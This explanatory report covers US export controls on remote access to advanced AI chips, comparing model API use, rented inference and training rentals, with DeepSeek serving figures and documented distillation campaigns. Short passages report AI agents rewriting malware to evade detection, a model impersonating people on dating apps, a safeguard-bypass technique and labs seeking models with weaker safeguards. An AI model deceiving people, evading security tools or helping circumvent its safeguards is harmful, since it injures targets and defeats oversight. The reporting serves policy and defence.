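# Drawing the line in cloud AI access controls: model API queries, rented inference and training-scale rentals

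## Cloud services, computing power and export controls: the background

Remote access to advanced chips means using chips in another company's data centre over a network. The United States restricts sales of the fastest chips for artificial intelligence (AI) to China and a number of other countries, but a company that cannot buy such a chip may still be able to rent time on one abroad. American regulators have not defined "remote access", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and in ordinary use the term covers very different activities. A student in Shanghai who puts a question to a chatbot hosted in Virginia is using American chips remotely, and so is a company that rents ten thousand linked chips in Malaysia for two months to build its own model. An export rule that treated the two alike would either block the student's question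 or allow the company's rental.

The student has model API access, meaning the provider hosts the model and the user receives only its outputs. (An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a service, and a chatbot is a web page built on one.) The company in Malaysia has a training tenancy. A customer who rents chips to run an existing model falls between the two and has rented inference capacity.

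### Training, inference and how to measure them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights. The developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it generates them one at a time, making a new pass through its weights for each one.

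Training a model takes far more computing power than any single use of it, but the resulting weights last. Anyone who holds them can run the model on any suitable hardware, alter it or copy it.

Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it handles. A chatbot exchange of 1,000 tokens on a model that uses 100 billion weights therefore takes around 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, could do in a fifth of a second at its peak speed. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about 130 billion such exchanges. Real workloads run well below peak, so these figures are only accurate to about an order of magnitude, but that error is small compared with the difference between the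 two workloads.

Export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip rather than the job. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs just under 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which it handles twice as fast. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a rack of 72 B200s reaches 2,592,000, about as much as 164 H100s.

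TPP measures how fast chips can compute, while FLOP counts the operations they perform. A thousand chips have a tenth of the aggregate TPP of ten thousand, but can perform as many operations in ten months as the larger group does in one. In practice, developers cannot freely use fewer chips for longer. Training splits one calculation across many chips that must constantly exchange results, and Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that, with the technology of the time, large training runs needed chips in the same physical location. Answering separate questions doesn't require this constant exchange, since each chip or small group of chips can work on its own.

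### Who controls what in the cloud

Building an AI data centre costs a lot up front, so many developers rent computing power instead. Cloud companies offer several levels of service, which differ in who chooses the software.

| What the customer rents | What the customer supplies | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Raw servers (infrastructure as a service, IaaS) | Operating system, programs, model and data | Building, power, network and the physical chips |
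| A managed platform (platform as a service) | Its own programs and data, within the provider's tools | The above, plus operating systems and tools |
| A finished application (software as a service) | Requests and a few settings | Everything, including the model |

At the bottom level, the customer can install and run "arbitrary software", according to the standard definition reproduced by InterPARES Trust, an archives research project. The customer does not manage the underlying hardware but decides what it runs. A model API belongs at the top level because the provider chooses the model, keeps the weights on its own machines, and can refuse requests.

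These commercial layers do not match the three kinds of access. A company that rents eight chips to run a downloaded model and a company that rents eight thousand to train a new one are both buying IaaS, perhaps from the same provider under the same form of contract. They differ in how many chips they rent and what they use them for, and the name of the service indicates neither. Some managed platforms complicate the classification further by letting a customer fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller body of data) without handling a server. Heim and colleagues dealt with this in their proposals by including any service flexible enough for the customer to decide how to use the hardware and excluding services that offer ready-made models.

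Providers can see less of what customers do when they rent out servers than when they run the model themselves. The operator of a model API processes each question and answer with its own software, so it can read them unless it chooses not to. A company renting out servers has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues judged that this information would probably be enough to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate how much computing each job used, but not to identify a customer's training data, which would take direct access to the customer's code and files.

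### What counts as an export, and who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Commerce Control List describes the controlled items, and its Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how BIS mainly added Chinese firms to the Entity List after 2018, then in October 2022 began to control advanced AI chips themselves through the Commerce Control List. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In 2023 BIS extended the controls to these versions, in part by adopting total processing performance (TPP) as a test.

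The EAR cover all items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign goods with enough American content, and certain foreign goods made with American technology or software, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes to an American design can therefore remain under BIS's jurisdiction permanently. Moving it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its user or use within one foreign country can be a "transfer (in-country)".

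A duty to get a licence depends on both jurisdiction and an act that the regulations control. The basic act is the export, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, known as a deemed export. Technology here means know-how, such as manuals, plans or technical instruction.

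Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination country and partly on the buyer's ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to supply an advanced chip anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Such a company is referred to here as a restricted customer. Country Group D:5 consists of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and China (which includes Hong Kong for this purpose).

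The ultimate-parent test covers buyers that a list of names can miss, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. In November 2020 the Chinese company Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, and according to the Congressional Research Service the new company resumed licensing technology from American firms. Under today's rules for advanced AI chips, the sale would make no difference, because the new owners were also Chinese. But the test applies only to the chip's buyer and the buyer's parents, so a Singapore company with Singaporean owners is not a restricted customer even if all its clients are in Beijing.

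An export that needs a licence can still be approved. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications for restricted customers under a presumption of denial. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review.

### Why using a chip remotely was not an export

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied by letter to a company that had asked about "grid" and cloud computing. BIS wrote that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It followed that the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

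The letter left some exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software, or controlled instructions for using the service, would be exporting. An American provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, but the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running.

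BIS also reasoned that a cloud provider is not ordinarily the exporter when a foreign customer downloads data from an American server, because the customer gets the main benefit of the transfer. The customer cannot be the exporter either, since the EAR reserve that role for a person in the United States. By this logic, a foreign company could have trained a model on rented American servers and downloaded the weights to its own country without anyone being the exporter.

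The letter also considered a limit on remote use that was already in the regulations. Nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not gain access, whether "physically or computationally", to computers exported under a particular licence exception. BIS decided that the limit did not apply to a cloud that spread work across many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That practical objection is much weaker for a training tenancy, in which one customer occupies an identifiable block of chips for weeks.

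In November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same logic to software. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* found no export of software when a customer uses a program in the cloud without downloading it, sending in data and getting processed data back. This is close to what happens with a model API, though no one in 2014 had such models in mind. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with letting the online software industry grow without each customer interaction being treated as a possible export. The firm also stresses that BIS wrote these opinions for particular facts and never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud.

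The position made sense when the worry was that a rival might acquire a machine or learn how to build one. But with the 2022 chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to limit what China could compute, and a company that rents a chip gets the same computation as one that owns it. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could send their work to supercomputers in other countries, possibly including the United States. In October 2023, BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was still evaluating a regulatory response.

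BIS then asked the public how a cloud provider could recognise customers who develop large AI models "with potential capabilities of concern". It suggested identifying such models by the number of weights, the amount of computing used in training or the amount of training data. It also invited designs for chips that could work together in a group of, say, 256 but could barely communicate beyond it, so that buyers could train small and medium models but not the largest. Both questions were about building models at scale rather than using finished ones.

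In May 2025, a legal commentary published by Mondaq (2025) interpreted the 2023 reply as an admission that the chip rules did not cover IaaS. Restricted customers had meanwhile acted on the same view by renting capacity in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia (A&amp;O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for advanced chips bound for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to restricted customers. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 wording, which covered chips supplied "for an entity" of that kind, already applied to some of these rentals. Several law firms find this hard to reconcile with its earlier statements.

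### Four questions for telling kinds of access apart

A regulator who wants to treat the student and the training tenant differently needs a reason that also settles the cases in between. Most of the available reasons come from four questions.

1. What does the customer keep when access ends? A chatbot user keeps text. A company that has trained a model keeps the weights, and cutting off its account afterwards does not take them back.
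2. How much computing power does the customer get? The purpose of the chip controls is to limit computing power, so a rental that supplies as much of it as a forbidden shipment would is hard to defend on that ground, whatever the customer does with the chips.
3. Does the provider control the model, and can it see how the customer uses it? A provider that can read requests and refuse them can stop some misuse without any export rule. One that only rents out servers has no view of what the model is producing.
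4. How many ordinary users would a restriction touch? Heim and colleagues observe that cloud customers range from individuals to governments and that only a small number of organisations can afford to develop the most advanced models. A rule for the largest rentals affects a few companies, whereas one for chatbots could affect millions of people.

For the student and the company in Malaysia, all four answers agree, but in other cases they can differ. A start-up that rents eight chips for a weekend to fine-tune a downloaded model uses very little computing power but keeps a new set of weights. A large firm that sends billions of requests a day to a hosted model may use thousands of chips' worth of computing power and keep only the outputs, though it could train its own model on those outputs, a technique called distillation.

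## Model API access: the customer receives outputs only

Model API access means sending requests over the internet to a model that the provider hosts and controls, and receiving only its outputs. The definition excludes downloading a model and running it on one's own machines, because the provider does not host it. It also excludes renting servers and choosing which model to run on them, because the customer controls the model. A service that lets customers download the weights does not qualify either, because they receive more than outputs.

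### One request, from account to bill

To use a model this way, a company opens an account, usually with an email address and a means of payment, and receives a key, a secret code that identifies the account. Its software sends the key with every prompt. The provider's servers check that the key is valid and that the account is within its rate limit, a cap on how much it can send per minute. They may also run the prompt through a classifier, a smaller model that flags prohibited requests.

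The prompt then goes to a group of chips that already hold the model's weights in memory. Loading a large model is slow, so the provider keeps it loaded. The provider processes many customers' prompts together, and a single pass through the weights may serve dozens of customers. The chips produce the answer token by token, and the provider bills for the tokens in both the prompt and the answer. The customer never learns which chips ran the model and has no claim on them afterwards.

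These steps leave records that the provider can search. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described using network addresses and other data attached to requests to link thousands of accounts to particular Chinese laboratories, and some to individual researchers. A provider loses some of these records if it agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers. For Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic instead kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that policy caused real problems with customers.

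The provider can answer queries without sending the customer the weights. A 1,000-token answer takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights of a 100-billion-weight model take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. An intruder on the provider's servers could still try to smuggle the weights out in pieces. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US rule of January 2025 that the government left unenforced and rescinded in November 2026, covered this risk in its conditions for approved data-centre operators. Operators had to cap the output rate of every interface through which someone could reach the weights of the most advanced models. Where the weights could leak out within six months, operators had to restrict access to a narrow API.

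Sending out 200 gigabytes, the size of one model, over six months takes about 13 kilobytes a second, or roughly 3,000 tokens of text a second. A popular service sends out far more than that, so a cap on volume cannot protect the weights on its own, and BIS also told operators to secure the API against extraction. The rescission removed the export control on model weights too, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so protecting them is largely up to the companies that own them.

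The answers to all four questions from the background section therefore favour leniency for an ordinary API customer. The customer keeps only text and uses very little computing power, the provider can refuse to serve it, and a restriction would affect a great many other people. Anthropic put the number of people with access to Fable 5 in the hundreds of millions.

### The argument for leaving API queries out of chip controls

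The argument has four premises:

1. The customer gets no weights, so it leaves with nothing it can run.
2. Each customer gets little computing power and cannot use it to build a model.
3. The provider can see misuse and stop it without a licensing rule.
4. A restriction would burden millions of ordinary users.

A company that saves enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. This is the one large exception to the claim that API customers leave with nothing they can run. That training still requires chips, so an effective chip control should limit the company at that stage.

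The claim about computing power holds for one person's queries but is weaker for a whole country's. When a Chinese company sends queries to an American data centre, its own chips don't have to process them and are free for other work, including training. But the customer cannot switch the provider's chips to other work. It can only buy answers from one model, at the provider's price, for as long as the provider agrees to sell them.

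Providers' ability to stop misuse matters most where the outputs themselves are dangerous, as in two cases Anthropic reported in which the attackers needed neither model weights nor chips of their own. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in a spying operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator, apparently a state spy, who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rewrote it until it went undetected.

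Anthropic disrupted both operations, which it could not have done if the spies had been running their own copy of a model. But providers also miss misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic sells no access, but the operator returned within days. These cases support checks on who uses the most capable models and for what, but they give little support to a limit on computing power, because a hacking campaign can do its damage with less computing power than an ordinary business customer uses.

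A government could in principle limit the burden on ordinary users by restricting only certain models or certain people. The United States tried such a restriction in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that other public models could produce the same results.

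Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026). A government can therefore cut off a hosted model without any rule about chips. But sorting customers by nationality is hard for a service that does not normally ask for it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed nationality checks.

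Despite these objections, there is a good case for keeping API queries out of rules that count chips, but a much weaker one for leaving them unregulated. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule let approved operators sell API access unless the United States also restricted it at home. Heim and colleagues left hosted models out of their proposals, but added that the same oversight methods could help if a government wanted to regulate those models.

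### Hard cases

Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a customised version of its model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that version. This is still model API access as long as the provider keeps the customised weights, because the customer loses the model when its account closes. However, the customer has directed some training on the provider's chips. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS treated fine-tuning as a suitable use for a narrow API. It also let approved operators fine-tune the most advanced models with up to 25 percent of the computation used in the original training, which is itself a large job when the original run was very large.

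A customer that sends a very large number of queries still receives only outputs, but it can get a large amount of computing power. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. Running a 100-billion-weight model at peak speed, they could process roughly 320 billion tokens a day, or 320 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens. A customer that came near this volume would be getting as much computing power as a sizeable rental supplies.

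With a reseller, the end user still receives only outputs, but the provider's records contain the reseller's account and may not identify who wrote the prompt. The provider cannot refuse a user it doesn't know about. Many resellers are legitimate, such as cloud platforms that offer several companies' models, but others exist to get around regional bans. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers believed that Kimi was answering. One of them, whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person.

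The hardest case is an API that serves a restricted customer's own model. If a Beijing company rents chips in Malaysia, loads its model onto them and sells access to the public, the public has model API access. The Beijing company has rented inference capacity, because it chose the model and holds the weights. Each relationship between a supplier and a customer is therefore classified separately, even when one website involves two. The Beijing company's classification is the same if the Malaysian host runs the interface and the company only uploads its weights. It changes if a host decides by itself to offer a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the model's developer is then not a customer. The November 2026 rule appears to follow similar reasoning, because it covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted customer, including through an intermediary.

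### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes or collects a large set of prompts, saves the teacher's answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can also write new practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, so that the developer can train the student towards the attempts that scored well. A developer that owns both models can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, but an API customer usually gets only the finished text.

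Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The teacher model saves them money by supplying good examples. Without one, they have to pay experts to write worked solutions or let the model they are training find them by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up skills and habits of reasoning, but not the teacher's weights. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its own experiments had produced large gains from fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over, in part because many are filters and account checks that run outside the model.

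Distillation can only partly replace ordinary training. American agencies refer to billions of tokens taken from American models, whereas a large model learns from trillions of words. A distiller therefore still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it. Anthropic used this point in February 2026 to argue that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. Although the company has long supported those controls, its reasoning is sound for the training stage. It is less convincing for the collection stage, where the teacher model runs on the American provider's chips and the distiller needs little more than accounts and money.

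### The documented campaigns

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. In the letter, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved from copying models' written reasoning to longer processes that combine generated data, data cleaning and reinforcement learning.

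On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). Anthropic's September report covered seven laboratories and put the number of Alibaba exchanges at more than 151 million for May to July.

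| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
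| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts itself.

The US government then backed the American companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data acquired through distillation.

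China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics say American companies also trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

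The evidence that large campaigns took place seems strong, since the agencies and several companies describe the same firms and methods. It is less certain how much the campaigns contributed to the Chinese models. Anthropic's counts measure traffic, and Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to portray rivals as stealing its lead.

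The agencies' dates also need care. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 first appeared that January. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the list, but it is not evidence that the original R1 was trained on outputs from either model.

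### The companies' own limits on customers

AI companies have set their own limits, partly because export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that they had been using foreign subsidiaries to get access. It also mentioned distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described this as the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers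 because of their ownership, and said it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

The ownership test resembles the ultimate-parent test for chip sales, but the two differ in what the enforcer can observe. An AI company can apply its limit to one account within minutes and review that account's activity. It can also ask for identification. Anthropic now bans accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country and then fail an identity check.

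But accounts are easy to replace. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Several hundred chips are much harder to replace, since each one costs tens of thousands of dollars.

A chip-level rule would be a poor way to catch customers collecting a model's answers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At 1,000 tokens each on a 100-billion-weight model, these would use about 1 percent of the capacity of 12,000,000 TPP. At an average of 50,000 tokens, which long coding sessions can reach, they would use nearly half, and perhaps more than all of it at realistic chip speeds. Even then, only someone who had used the provider's records to trace the accounts to Alibaba could add up the traffic.

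The security agencies recommended that providers share what they find with each other and with cloud platforms, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers whom a provider wrongly suspected. Uren (2026) doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States could stop distillation at all. Purchased transcripts are a particular problem because they may come from legitimate accounts.

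One company's limits also do not apply to its competitors. Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic saw no such attempts on Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

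## Rented inference capacity: the customer runs a model on rented chips

A customer rents inference capacity when it rents chips to run a model it chooses. A Beijing company that loads its model onto machines in Malaysia and sells access to the public does this on a large scale, while a call-centre consultancy that rents one server to try out a downloaded model does it on a small scale. Unlike a customer that trains a model, neither ends up with new weights. But both can choose a model without safeguards and get its answers without going through a model provider.

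Much of this business runs on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and fine-tune.

### Shared models, dedicated endpoints and bare servers

Under pay-per-token hosting, a provider runs a popular open-weight model on chips shared by many customers and charges for each token. Akamai, an American cloud company, offers Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models this way. With a dedicated endpoint, the provider reserves chips for one customer, who chooses the model, region and chip type and pays by the hour, even when the chips are idle. The customer can bring its own model, but the provider still runs the serving software. With a bare server, which is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents a machine and installs all the software itself.

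| Form | Who chooses the model | What the customer pays for | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-token hosting | The customer, from the provider's list | Tokens | The model, and each prompt and answer as its software handles them |
| Dedicated endpoint | The customer, which can bring its own | Chip-hours, including idle ones | The model, the volume of traffic, and usually prompts and answers in passing |
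| Bare server | The customer | Server-hours | Bills and basic readings from the hardware |

A provider that can see prompts may decide not to keep them. Akamai stores neither prompts nor answers, so it could not search a customer's history as Anthropic did when looking for distillation accounts.

Pay-per-token hosting of an open-weight model is technically model API access, but losing an account matters less than with a closed model such as Claude, because the customer can download the same weights and run them on a rented server.

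The form of the rental can also decide whether a law applies. A US Senate bill on remote access covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which includes bare servers but probably not dedicated endpoints. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended adding managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model.

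### How serving a model works

The chips answer a prompt in two stages. In the first, prefill, they process the whole prompt in parallel, because every token in it is already known. They save intermediate results for each token in a store called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer, reading both the weights and the cache for each new token. If a later prompt begins with the same text, as in a long conversation, the provider can reuse the saved results and skip most of the prefill.

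Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory tends to limit decode. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, published on 1 March 2025 after a week of software releases, describes how the company serves its models. On an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, software from that week could move 3,000 gigabytes a second out of memory and perform 580 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 190 operations for every byte. Producing one token for one user takes about one operation per byte of weights, so a chip serving one person would leave more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

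This is why providers process many customers' requests together, which is called batching. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user's answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe balancing the two as a problem for every serving system.

Memory sets another limit, since the chips have to hold all the weights and a separate cache for each user. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, at 1.6 trillion weights, of which only 49 billion take part in producing any one token. Models like this divide many of their weights into "experts" and send each token to a few of them, so the rule of thumb of two operations per weight applies only to the active weights. The full set still has to be in memory, and at one byte per weight it would fill 20 H100s, leaving no room for caches. The serving software vLLM can spread one shared copy of the experts over many chips, which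 leaves more room for caches.

Inference requires some linking between chips, but far less than training does. Users' questions are independent of each other, so a provider that needs more capacity can start another copy of the model in another building or country. DeepSeek's copies used groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports that a team from the cloud company DaoCloud served the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 24 Nvidia B300s, with a target of at most 20 milliseconds per output token.

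Bigger groups work better up to a point. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) found that each server's output rises as more servers join the group. So it makes sense to serve the largest models on groups of dozens of chips, or a hundred or more, but there is little reason to link thousands.

### What it takes to serve DeepSeek's users

Few AI companies disclose how many chips they use to serve a model. DeepSeek did so for the 24 hours ending at noon Beijing time on 28 February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, and on 278 servers at the peak. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

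The figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek reported an average speed per server of 73,700 tokens a second for reading and 14,800 for writing. At those speeds, the day's traffic would occupy about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, together almost exactly the reported average.

DeepSeek estimated the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. The day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices. DeepSeek noted that actual revenue was much lower because V3's prices were lower, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night.

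The company has since disclosed more, but has not given a chip count again. In October 2026 it released its serving software, DeepInfer, and said that a single cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*. On 1 December it published live figures for Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and for an unnamed competitor's chips, which the industry generally takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

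| | February 2025 | October to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | V3 and R1 | V4.1 Flash |
| Chips | 1,814 H800s on average | undisclosed |
| Tokens a day | 776 billion | 155 trillion in one cluster |
| Input already in the cache | 56.3% | 97.2% |
| Output speed per user | 20 to 22 tokens a second | 138 on Huawei chips, 239 on the competitor's |

The increase from 776 billion to 155 trillion overstates the growth in computing work. If the cache also supplied 97 percent of the 2026 input in October, the cluster read roughly 4 trillion new tokens a day, about 16 times the 2025 figure of 266 billion.

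Small renters struggle to match these economics. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (2026) describes how The Call Center Doctors, an American consultancy, rented four Nvidia H200s to run V4.1 Flash for its coding agents. The server cost $441 a day, while the same work through DeepSeek's own API would have cost between $184 and $223. The consultancy also paid for idle hours, and most of the server's time went to reprocessing earlier conversation.

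### Why inference at scale has strategic value

Computing power per answer matters more with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, could use 10,000 times as much computing on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A developer with more chips can therefore get better answers from the same weights, at least on some problems.

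Agents greatly increase the number of answers a model has to generate. The call-centre consultancy's agents used 51 billion tokens on their busiest day, about a fifteenth of what DeepSeek served worldwide on one day in February 2025. Most of those tokens were cached text, which takes little compute to process, but a single small business now generates traffic that would have been noticeable on a global service less than two years earlier. A country that wants its companies to run agents will need a lot of inference capacity.

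How much a limited supply of chips would constrain military and intelligence users depends on the task. A hacking campaign can do its damage with few chips, but surveillance uses computing power for as long as it runs, so the supply of chips could limit how many cameras or phone calls a state can process. The Senate bill that IAPS analysed names both offensive cyber operations and surveillance campaigns as examples. American guidance took longer to move beyond training. In May 2025, BIS was still warning suppliers about cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

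Revenue from inference can also pay for training. According to Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China's AI commercialization?*, DeepSeek's annualised revenue could reach $1 billion in 2026, and API use is the main source of revenue for AI companies. But OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek raised far more from investors this year, about 150 billion yuan ($22 billion), and that the largest share will go to its own data centre. Serving customers therefore pays for only a small part of the company's growth for now, though the revenue may help persuade investors.

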